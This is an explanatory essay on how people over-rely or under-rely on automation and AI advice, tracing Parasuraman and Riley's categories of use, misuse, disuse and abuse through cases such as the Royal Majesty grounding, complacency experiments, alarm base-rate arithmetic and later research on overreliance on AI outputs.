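# Misuse and disuse of automation, and what counts as overreliance on AI

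## What does it mean to rely on automation, and how does reliance differ from trust?

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person used to do or could do. Examples include autopilots and programs that estimate how risky a loan is. People who work with such systems can rely on them too much or too little. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these two errors misuse and disuse, in a set of four categories that also includes use and abuse. By "misuse" they meant overreliance, not malicious use. Researchers who study how people take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance instead. Both sets of terms assume some idea of what it means to rely on a machine, which two cases from before the current wave of AI help clarify.

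### A ship and a paper mill

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using position data from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for a second and showed two short codes, which remained on its three-inch-high display, but nobody on the bridge noticed. Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. At 10:25 the next evening, it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its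 officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the autopilot, so the chart was not an independent check. They also counted on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was dead-reckoning too, from the same compass and speed data, the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent. The bridge had a second, independent radio-navigation receiver, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The board concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing its position with the GPS position.

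In the last hours, the second officer failed to find a buoy that should have been there. He told the captain he had seen it, and later testified that he said so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where none should have been visible, then blue and white water dead ahead, but he did not act on either report.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system", then the cruise line's training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The board also noted that the GPS had performed well for three and a half years, which may have persuaded the officers that they didn't need a second source of position.

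Disuse, the opposite error, is less well documented. The usual example comes from *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book about workplaces that were converting to computers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work on reliance often cites, Lee and See mention in one sentence that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, reproduces passages from the book that tell more of the operators' side. Operators who had known the process through their senses now had to work through symbols on a screen, and workers felt that they could no longer see or touch their work. Zuboff writes of "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". An engineer quoted in *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of the book, explained that anyone who saw a dash on the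 screen had to be able to relate it to a room 25 feet square and 24 feet high, full of pulp.

The Royal Majesty case is better supported than the mill case. An official investigation established where the ship was and where its officers thought it was. Lee and See did not estimate the benefit lost at the mills, so that case is better evidence that workers rejected a system than that the system would have helped them.

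### Automation, aids and advice

Parasuraman and Riley define automation as a machine performing a function that a person once performed. Lee and See define it as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". By their definition, a program that only makes recommendations still counts as automation, because it selects and transforms information even when a person makes the decision. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly in *A Survey of AI Reliance*. They separate automation, which carries out tasks, from AI, which makes predictions, though they concede that the line is blurring. The broad sense is more useful for comparing older cases with newer ones. For example, an officer who reads a position off a receiver and a loan officer who reads a risk score off a screen must both decide what to do with a number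 from a machine.

An aid is a system that supports a person's decision but leaves it to them to make. Its output is advice, which can be a recommendation, a prediction, an estimate or a warning.

Ground truth is the correct answer to the case at hand, which an observer can use to score both the advice and the person's decision. On the Royal Majesty, it was the ship's actual position. Ground truth often becomes known late, and sometimes never. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend, gives its estimate to a judge before anyone can know the answer. If the judge then keeps the defendant in prison, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by choosing cases whose answers they already know. People at work can rarely do that, and this difference matters when judging whether their reliance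 is excessive.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Relying on automation means letting a system act or following its advice, whereas trust is an attitude toward the system. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A ship's officer would have no need to trust the GPS if he could see the ship's true position at a glance, or if nothing depended on knowing it.

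Earlier writers used the word "trust" more loosely. Some meant an expectation about how another party would perform. Others meant a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to that party, as in the 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See call the most widely used. A few meant the state of risk itself. Eckhardt and colleagues quote a definition by Wickens, also from 1995, on which trust is the extent to which a pilot "believes that, and behaves as if" the automation will do its job reliably. Including behavior in the definition makes it contradictory to say that a pilot fully trusts the autopilot but flies by hand anyway, when this can happen and needs explaining.

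Lee and See sort this out with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, which has four links.

1. **Belief.** A person holds beliefs about the system, formed from experience and from whatever information is available.
2. **Attitude.** The person evaluates those beliefs, partly by feeling, and the result is an attitude. Trust belongs here.
3. **Intention.** The attitude inclines the person to form an intention, such as to use the system for the next task.
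4. **Behavior.** The intention becomes an act so far as circumstances and the person's own mental capacity allow. Reliance belongs here.

An officer on the Royal Majesty might have believed that the GPS had been accurate for years (belief) and so trusted it to keep the ship safe (attitude). That trust might have led the officer to plan to take the hourly position from the GPS, with the other receiver as a backup (intention), and then to copy the GPS coordinates onto the chart each hour (behavior).

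Distinguishing trust from the intention to rely on automation, and both from actual reliance, is useful because other factors can come between them. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but do not have enough time to engage it. Suppose a process in a plant starts to run out of control and setting up the automatic controller takes a minute. An operator with thirty seconds to act will work by hand. Someone who looked only at the behavior would record a rejection of the automation, but would be wrong to infer distrust.

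People can also rely on automation they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience with it but still bases a sentence on it, either for want of an alternative or to hand off some of the responsibility. Zuboff's (1981) *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, a working paper based on fieldwork in several large organizations, describes a bank data analyst in a similar position. The analyst, called Linda Winthrop in the paper, had little or no trust in the system that supplied most of her information, but her job required her to use it. She kept parallel records and often redid the calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. Her case also shows that reliance comes in degrees, since she depended on the system for data but not for arithmetic.

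People also leave systems unused for reasons other than distrust. Another bank in the same paper installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts, but six months later none of the twenty had ever used it. One asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" The analysts saw the system as intruding on the part of the work they regarded as theirs, so proof that its calculations were always right might not have persuaded them to use it.

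Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See list workload, the operator's self-confidence and the effort of engaging the system among the other influences. They also report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect. The questionnaire measured a general disposition, not trust in the particular system, so the result does not show that trust makes people vigilant. But it is a good reason not to assume that people will behave as their questionnaire answers suggest. The same caution applies to over-trust, which is trust that exceeds what a system can do. A pilot may trust an autopilot too much and still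 come to no harm because the airline's procedures require a manual check.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an inanimate object, a view for which Eckhardt and colleagues cite Hawley and Holton. If they are right, much of the research on "trust in automation" needs another word for its subject. The dispute does not affect reliance, because whether an officer copied coordinates from the GPS does not depend on what we call the officer's state of mind.

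### Supervising a system and taking its advice

People rely on automation in two basic situations, and reliance looks different in each.

A person who supervises a system that acts by itself, such as an autopilot, relies on it by switching it on and then not intervening. This reliance is usually invisible. An officer who has checked the ship's position against an independent source and found it correct does the same thing at the helm as one who has checked nothing, so an observer has to look at what each of them monitored to tell them apart. The NTSB described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop", someone who used to gather information in order to steer and who now watches equipment that does both. A person can also rely on an alarm's silence, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. Lee and See treat this kind of reliance as a choice between engaging and disengaging the automation,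 which they admit is a simplification. A real autopilot has several modes, and a person may rely on one and not on another.

In the second situation, the system offers advice that the person can accept or reject. COMPAS gives the judge an estimate, but the judge decides the sentence and relies on COMPAS to the extent that the sentence follows the estimate. Nothing happens until the judge acts, whereas a ship on autopilot keeps moving even if its officers do nothing. Both situations can occur in the same workplace. The officers of the Royal Majesty supervised the autopilot, but they also accepted information they could have rejected when they copied coordinates onto the chart.

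It is difficult to tell whether a person followed advice, because we have to know what they would have decided without it. This is true even though every case ends in a decision, which makes following advice sound easier to observe than failing to intervene. Experimenters use two procedures, which deal with this difficulty differently.

The simpler procedure shows the advice along with the task. A participant reads a defendant's file, sees at the same time that the program predicts a new offense, and gives one answer. Much real software works similarly, with the recommendation already on the screen when the user opens the case. If the participant also predicts a new offense, the advice may have persuaded them, or they may have given the same answer after reading the file alone. A comparison group that works without advice can show how often people reach that answer unaided, but not whether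 this participant would have.

In the other procedure, the participant reads the file and commits to a prediction, sees the program's prediction, and then gives a final answer. Eckhardt and colleagues trace the design to research on how people take advice from one another, where it is called the judge-advisor system; the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. A participant who first predicts no new offense, sees the program predict one and then changes the answer has very probably done so because of the advice. When the first answer already matches the advice, the procedure reveals little, and some researchers hold that reliance is observable only where the two differ. Even if they are right about what an experimenter can observe, reliance may also occur when the two match, because the program's agreement may stop a person from looking any further. The person's first and final answers will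 be identical whether it did or not.

Asking for a first answer also changes the situation under study, because participants must work through the case alone before they see the advice, which people shown the advice from the start need not do. Results from one procedure may therefore not carry over to the other. Someone who wants to know how people treat a tool that displays its recommendation immediately has reason to prefer the procedure that shows the advice from the start, despite its ambiguity.

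## What did Parasuraman and Riley mean by use, misuse, disuse and abuse?

The terms misuse and disuse come from research on operators, the people who run equipment such as aircraft and plants and who may watch a machine for hours before they have to step in. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed theory and experiments on how operators deal with automation. They observed that most writing on automation concerned technical matters such as sensors, controls and software, whereas their four categories concern the operators who work with automation and the designers and managers who decide what the operators will work with.

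### Use

Parasuraman and Riley define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. A pilot who turns off the autopilot to land by hand is therefore also "using" automation. The term applies whether or not the choice was a good one. It doesn't cover people who have no choice, such as the bank analyst Linda Winthrop, whose job required her to work with a system she distrusted.

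Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, mental workload (how much of a person's attention and effort their tasks take up) and risk influence the use of automation. They add that these influences interact and that individuals differ widely, which makes it hard to predict whether a given operator will use a given system.

In earlier work, Riley had proposed that operators' use of automation depends on how well they think they could do the task themselves, as well as on how much they trust the automation. Two operators who trust a controller equally may therefore treat it differently if only one is confident of running the process by hand. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, describes how Riley tested this theory in 1996. Undergraduates had to sort characters into letters and numbers, and to pull a marker back to its target whenever a random disturbance moved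 it. They could hand the sorting to an automated system, which was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. Under normal conditions 35 percent of them used it, and under high workload 50 percent did. The proportion did not drop after the automation failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept the automation on the whole time it was failing.

A character was either a letter or a number, so a system that was right half the time did no better than a coin toss. Students who declined it lost no accuracy, so their low use was not in itself a mistake. But Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, report that Riley's students favored manual control even where it was clearly not the best strategy. In similar experiments, then, students worked by hand when they should not have, and pilots kept using a system that had stopped working. These opposite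 errors fit Parasuraman and Riley's warning about prediction.

Habit may explain part of it. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe experiments by Lee and Moray, published in 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems manually or automatically and switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. An earlier theory of trust predicted that each failure would sharply reduce trust, which would then slowly recover, so the experimenters looked for people switching to manual control after a failure, but few did. Some participants favored manual control and others automation, and most stayed with their choice for the rest of the session.

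### Misuse

Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance on automation, which they say can result in failures of monitoring or in decision biases. By this definition, a crew that relied too much on a GPS receiver for three years would be misusing it even if the receiver worked throughout and no harm resulted. But the definition doesn't specify how much reliance is too much, which someone would need to know to identify misuse before an accident.

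A monitoring failure occurs when a person supervising a system does not notice that it has gone wrong. Parasuraman and Riley write that the operator's workload affects monitoring, as do the automation's reliability, the consistency of that reliability, and how noticeable the indicators of the automation's state are. The codes on the Royal Majesty's GPS display, which nobody on the bridge noticed, are an example of a poor indicator.

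*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the main experimental evidence. Pilots and accident investigators had long used "complacency" to explain why crews missed things, but no experiment had shown that automation could make people worse at catching its failures in this way. In two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an experiment with the same design, involving 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

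Each participant had three tasks on one screen. For tracking, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle in the center of a window. For fuel management, they turned pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure meters for malfunctions, which occurred when a pointer moved away from the middle. A program did most of this monitoring. When it detected a malfunction, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If neither of them caught the malfunction, it cleared ten seconds after it began.

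Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The program caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) at high reliability and nine (56.25 percent) at low reliability, leaving the rest for the participant. In one group, reliability stayed constant throughout, high for half the participants and low for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. On average, the program caught about 72 percent of the malfunctions in each group.

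The researchers expected harm to come from a program behaving consistently. They drew on what the psychologist Ellen Langer calls premature cognitive commitment: people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens as they encounter it again in the same form. They predicted that a program that always behaves the same way would encourage this, while one whose performance keeps changing would keep people willing to revise their view.

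The results matched the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the program's failures they caught in the first ten minutes, but they did in all eleven later blocks. The group with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the failures, while the group with constant reliability continued to catch few. When the program stopped detecting anything in the last twenty minutes of the 1992 experiment, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer failures than the other group.

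Some simpler explanations of the alternating group's accuracy do not fit the results. Both groups had detected malfunctions about equally well in practice, when they did all the monitoring themselves, and the alternating group's accuracy did not come with slower responses. A larger number of failures apparently did not keep that group alert either, because people who had seven failures to catch per block did not do significantly better than people who had two. This last result surprised the researchers. People seem to have watched a program that missed seven of sixteen malfunctions no more closely than the better one, even though it gave them little reason for confidence. However, the groups were small, and an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference between the two levels of reliability.

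The effect depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. Participants could evidently see the failures, but missed them when tracking and fuel management competed for their attention. In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on those two tasks, but also to supervise the program and catch whatever it missed. Because both groups received the same instructions, the instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups. They are, however, one reason researchers dispute whether missed failures prove complacency.

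Gawron summarizes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that people in aviation reported to a NASA-run system between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error of awareness in these reports, and here too the most common reason was distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted overreliance on automation as a separate reason, but the experiments suggest that distraction and overreliance are hard to separate, because people missed the program's failures only when they had other tasks to do.

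Researchers have had less success in predicting which people will miss failures. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues that gave 40 undergraduates the same questionnaire and a similar set of tasks. High scorers in that study were worse at monitoring, as one would expect, and also at tracking. Because these two small studies conflict, an employer could not use the questionnaire to pick out operators who are likely to miss failures.

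Decision biases, the other result of misuse, occur in people who take a system's advice rather than supervise it. Dzindolet and colleagues connect them with automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka coined in 1996 for using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which a computer gave some pilots a poor plan for changing their route. Many of them explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

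A crash in December 1995 illustrates how people can take a machine's output as an answer even when it isn't a recommendation. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending toward Cali, Colombia, typed in part of the code for a radio beacon ahead of them. The flight computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew selected the top entry, as they were used to doing, although the computer had not recommended it. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them. The plane began to turn toward it and hit a mountain.

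Dzindolet and colleagues also measured how much a wrong answer from an aid influences people. They showed participants about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, roughly half of which contained a soldier in camouflage. A computer aid then displayed "present" or "absent", and the participant decided whether a soldier was there. On a scale where 0 means no errors, participants' error was 0.27 on photographs where the aid was wrong and 0.13 where it was right. The pattern held whether the aid was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. The aid clearly influenced participants, but they were far from following it blindly, since anyone who always followed it would have been wrong every time it was wrong.

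### Disuse

Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Parasuraman and Riley describe many real incidents in which people ignored warnings they did not trust, with disastrous results. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms often come from a mistake in design. An alarm's designer has to choose how much evidence of a fault should set it off. The less evidence the alarm requires, the fewer faults it will miss, but the more often it will sound when nothing is wrong. Designers often make this choice without considering the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs.

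An invented example shows why the base rate matters so much. A machine checks itself regularly, and a fault is present in 1 check out of 1,000. The alarm sounds in 99 percent of the checks with a fault and in 5 percent of the checks without one. Over 100,000 checks, it would produce the following results.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
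| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

The alarm sounds 5,094 times, and 99 of those alarms are real, which is about 2 percent. An operator would hear roughly fifty false alarms for every true one. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of faults that set off the alarm and *f* for the share of healthy checks that do, is:

probability of a fault, given an alarm = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

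With these numbers, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.04995), or 0.019. Even if the alarm caught every fault, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more, but the designer would have to cut it from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent to make half of the alarms real. The device's usefulness also depends on how common faults are. On a machine that had a fault in 1 check out of 10, 69 percent of the original device's alarms would be real.

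Whether an operator who ignores the 2 percent alarm is disusing it depends on how disuse is defined. If disuse simply means leaving automation unused, then ignoring the alarm is disuse. But "underutilization" implies that the operator should have used it more, and Dzindolet and colleagues make that explicit. On their reading, disuse is failing to rely on an aid when a rational decision maker would, because relying on it would bring the largest gains or the smallest losses. Under that definition, whether ignoring the alarm is disuse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

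Suppose responding to an alarm takes ten minutes and always prevents the damage when the fault is real. Someone who responded to all 5,094 alarms would spend 849 hours and prevent damage from 99 faults, or about 8.6 hours per fault. If an undetected fault stops a packing line for an hour, ignoring the alarm is sensible, and it is hard to call that underuse. If the fault is an engine fire, 8.6 hours of work is trivial compared with the damage, and ignoring the alarm is a serious mistake even though any given alarm is almost certainly false. An alarm that is usually wrong can still be very informative. When this one sounds, the probability of a fault rises from 0.1 percent to 1.9 percent, and when it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1 in 95,000.

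The calculation also affects how we should interpret the disasters. After an accident, investigators know that the alarm was real, so the operator's decision to ignore it looks indefensible. But no accident report records the thousands of times operators ignored a false alarm without harm. Disasters therefore show that ignoring alarms can do great harm, but we can learn little from them about how often it was wrong.

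In practice, operators may glance at a second instrument instead of responding fully or ignoring an alarm. This takes a few seconds and reveals most false alarms. Operators can also misjudge how trustworthy an alarm is. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Bliss and co-workers reduced the cry-wolf effect by publicizing an alarm's trustworthiness. That would help operators who underestimate an alarm's trustworthiness, but those who had correctly worked out that 98 percent of their alarms were false would still need a better alarm or an easier way to check it.

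Clearer examples of disuse come from experiments without alarms. In a second set of studies with the soldier photographs, Dzindolet and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before seeing the aid's. After 200 photographs, the participants learned that they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. They had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. Some were first told how many errors they and the aid had made. Of those who learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent still chose their own decisions. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, the aid had made half as many errors as the participants, and 67 percent still chose to ignore it. These participants knew which choice would probably pay better, and nothing in the setup made the aid a burden to use. In one of the experiments,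 participants were asked to justify their choice, and 23 percent wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as they trusted themselves.

People relied on the aid in one set of studies and rejected it in the other. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing, since automation bias can only operate when people see the aid's answer before they decide. The evidence for this is indirect, as they acknowledge. The tasks also differed. In one set, participants judged photographs one at a time with the aid's answer in view, while in the other they made a single choice about whether their own record or the aid's would determine their pay, and some may have preferred to be paid for their own work.

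### Abuse

Parasuraman and Riley define automation abuse as designers automating functions, and managers putting the automation into service, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". Operators play no part in it. The definition is narrower than the word suggests to a modern reader, because it concerns how well people can do the job that remains and does not mention whether they lose pay, skill or standing.

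Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation. For example, a team designing a control room might automate every function that a computer can perform at a reasonable price. The operator is left with the rest, such as watching displays, acknowledging alarms and taking over when a program fails. The team has assigned these duties without considering whether people are good at them or whether one person could carry out all of them together.

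Parasuraman and Riley also claim that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The monitoring experiments suggest how it could promote misuse. A designer who gives an operator two demanding manual tasks while they supervise a program that behaves the same way every day recreates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed the program's failures. The designer could still truthfully say that the operator had been told to supervise the program.

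Abuse can plausibly lead to disuse through alarms. A manufacturer may set its alarm to sound at the slightest evidence because it expects more trouble over one missed fault than over a thousand false alarms. Operators then stop responding to the alarm. Even a conscientious designer can go wrong by testing the alarm alone. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 mathematical analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that the setting at which an aid performs best by itself is not the setting at which the person and the aid perform best together. A designer with regard for "human performance" would therefore have to consider both together.

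The paper's abstract presents the link between abuse and operators' errors as a possibility, and neither the monitoring experiments nor the alarm calculation tests it directly. To test it, researchers would have to compare workplaces where designers considered operators' performance with workplaces where designers did not. The link is still plausible, because designers and managers control most of the conditions that Parasuraman and Riley name as causes of misuse and disuse.

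### An uneven set of categories

"Use" is a neutral term for an operator's choice about automation. "Misuse" and "disuse" are criticisms of the operator, for relying on a system too much or too little. "Abuse" is a criticism of designers and managers, whose decisions come before the operator's and don't concern how much anyone relies on the system.

One event can therefore fall into more than one category. When an operator ignores an alarm that is wrong 98 percent of the time, it may be disuse by the operator and abuse by the designer who ignored the base rate. Calling the grounding of the Royal Majesty misuse is accurate, but the label covers only the officers' part in it. The NTSB also listed their employer's training and the design of the equipment among the causes.

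"Misuse" and "disuse" name what the operator did wrong, but some of the causes behind them are matters of design, such as the consistency of the automation, the visibility of its indicators and the threshold of its alarms. Parasuraman and Riley hoped that their analysis would lead to better design, training, policies and procedures, rather than concluding that operators should simply try harder. That emphasis can easily be lost when someone adopts the two terms without the list of causes, or without "abuse". Four years later, Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework around misuse and disuse and looked for the explanation in the operator's thinking, trust and motivation.

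The four terms also don't include one for appropriate reliance. "Use" covers operators who rely on a system exactly as much as they should, but also those who switch it on or off for bad reasons. Judging which operators chose well requires a standard of appropriate reliance, which the definitions of misuse and disuse depend on but don't provide. Dzindolet and colleagues used a rational decision maker who weighs gains against losses as the standard.

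## How did misuse and disuse become over-trust and overreliance?

Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse and disuse by what operators do, and listed trust as one of several influences on that behavior. Later researchers put trust at the center. Those who study AI advice then returned to behavior, but a much narrower kind, where the typical mistake is accepting a wrong answer.

### Trust that matches the machine

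The idea that there is a right amount of trust is older than the four terms. In 1987 Bonnie Muir published a model of trust between people and machines that dealt with how to calibrate users' trust in decision aids, or match it to what a system can do. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), Muir recommended making a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, letting users adjust the criteria by which they judge it, helping them decide which functions to hand over, and correcting poorly adjusted trust. On this view, a manufacturer who simply persuades operators to trust its product more may do harm.

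Seventeen years later, Lee and See combined this idea with Parasuraman and Riley's terms. They treat misuse and disuse as two kinds of inappropriate reliance. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capabilities, leads to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. Their diagram plots trust against capability, with overtrust above the diagonal, distrust below it, and calibrated trust on it. Calibrated trust leads to "appropriate use", a category missing from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 terms.

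Lee and See also changed the meaning of misuse. Parasuraman and Riley had defined it in 1997 as overreliance, which can result in failures. Lee and See's 2004 definition made it a kind of failure, in which people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so rely on a system when they should not. The officers of the Royal Majesty assumed that their GPS receiver was picking up satellites. They may have been misusing it for years by the 1997 definition, but it is hard to find any misuse by the 2004 definition before the antenna cable came loose, because the assumption was true until then. The word "inadvertently" also seems to exclude an operator who knowingly takes the risk of relying on a doubtful system.

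"Distrust" was an awkward choice for the opposite of overtrust. In ordinary English, someone who distrusts a program suspects it of being bad. By Lee and See's definition, a radiologist who expects a program to be right 95 percent of the time distrusts it if it is right 99 percent of the time. Many later writers say "under-trust" instead. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking users' trust while they work, defines both errors by subtraction:

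gap = *H* − *M*

Here *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. It counts as over-trust when *H* exceeds *M* by more than a set threshold, and as under-trust when *M* exceeds *H* by more than the same threshold. Suppose both estimates run from 0 to 1, with *H* at 0.85 and *M* at 0.70. The gap is 0.15, so the person over-trusts the machine if the threshold is 0.10 but is well calibrated if it is 0.20. The designer chooses the threshold, and *CRiDiT* recommends a lower one where the risks are higher.

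The subtraction only works if trust and trustworthiness are measured on the same scale, and questionnaires rarely do that. Someone who circles 6 out of 7 next to "I can rely on this system" has not estimated that it is right 86 percent of the time. Researchers can still check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that calibration is difficult to evaluate when there is only one system and it doesn't change. They write that a common approach is to look instead at whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

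Lee and See had already moved toward judging single cases. They wanted trust to be both calibrated and highly specific, meaning that it should attach to a particular function of the system and follow changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. For example, someone might trust a translation program with French contracts but not with French poems. At the extreme, a user would decide separately whether to trust each answer.

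### Accepting a wrong answer

Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, write that overreliance occurs when users "start accepting incorrect AI outputs". A later Microsoft review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, adds the opposite error, under-reliance, in which users ignore correct outputs. It classes accepting a correct output and rejecting an incorrect one as appropriate.

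Passi and colleagues also include a cause in each definition. People overrely because they overestimate the system or underestimate themselves, and underrely for the opposite reasons. The grid doesn't require such a misjudgment. A clerk who knows a program is unreliable, but accepts a wrong figure because the office is about to close, still falls in the overreliance square.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, connect this work explicitly to 1997, equating misuse with overreliance and disuse with underreliance. Their subject is large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They define overreliance as relying on such a model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect outputs or by inappropriately delegating decisions to it. They also say that definitions from different fields converge on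 three points:

1. Overreliance is typically unintentional.
2. It emerges from trust or expectations that do not match the system.
3. It produces measurable failures in judgment or oversight.

These points come more from Lee and See than from Parasuraman and Riley. "Unintentional" corresponds to Lee and See's "inadvertently", mismatched trust is what they call poor calibration, and overreliance involves a failure, as it does in their account. Parasuraman and Riley's definition of misuse doesn't mention intention or trust.

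The following table sets the versions side by side.

| 1997 term | As an attitude | As behavior | As a response to AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: switching automation on or off by choice | Nearest match: calibrated trust | Nearest match: appropriate reliance | Accepting correct advice or rejecting incorrect advice |
| Misuse: overreliance on automation | Over-trust | Overreliance | Accepting incorrect advice |
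| Disuse: neglect or underuse of automation | Distrust, later under-trust | Underreliance | Rejecting correct advice |
| Abuse: automating without due regard for human performance | None | None | None |

The rows for misuse and disuse fit best. The row for use fits poorly because Parasuraman and Riley applied the term to both good and bad choices, while the later terms in that row all describe forms of success. Abuse has no counterpart because the later terms all describe the person operating the automation.

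Reading across a row can also suggest that an attitude and a behavior always occur together. Lee and See avoid this in the caption to their diagram, writing only that overtrust "may lead to misuse". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) omits the "may" from its summary of them, in which trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse, "i.e., over-reliance". Spillner and colleagues go further and use "overtrust" for the behavior itself, defining it as accepting incorrect recommendations.

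### From a machine to an answer, and from a habit to a case

Parasuraman and Riley counted people who never turn a system on as cases of disuse. The bank analysts in Zuboff's fieldwork who never touched their credit program are a clear example, if the program would have helped them. They do not appear in the grid of accepted and rejected answers because they never saw an answer, so an experimenter who measures underreliance by counting rejected advice misses them. Ibrahim and colleagues keep part of this older sense by counting inappropriate delegation as overreliance, since delegation is a decision about using a system at all.

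Older research also had a separate word, "compliance", for accepting a machine's recommendation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows Meyer's 2004 distinction between reliance and compliance. Operators rely on an alarm when they take its silence to mean that all is well, and comply with it when they respond to its sounding. "Dependence" covers both. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* similarly separates passive reliance, in which an operator does not interfere with the automation, from active compliance, in which the operator accepts a recommendation or an alert.

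The distinction between reliance and compliance is useful because different alarm errors weaken each one. Missed faults make people less willing to rely on an alarm's silence, while false alarms make them less willing to comply when it sounds (the cry-wolf effect). An operator could therefore comply too little with an alarm and rely too much on its silence. Research on AI advice mostly uses "reliance" to mean compliance in this sense, so readers should check which behavior an older finding about reliance concerned before applying it to a chatbot.

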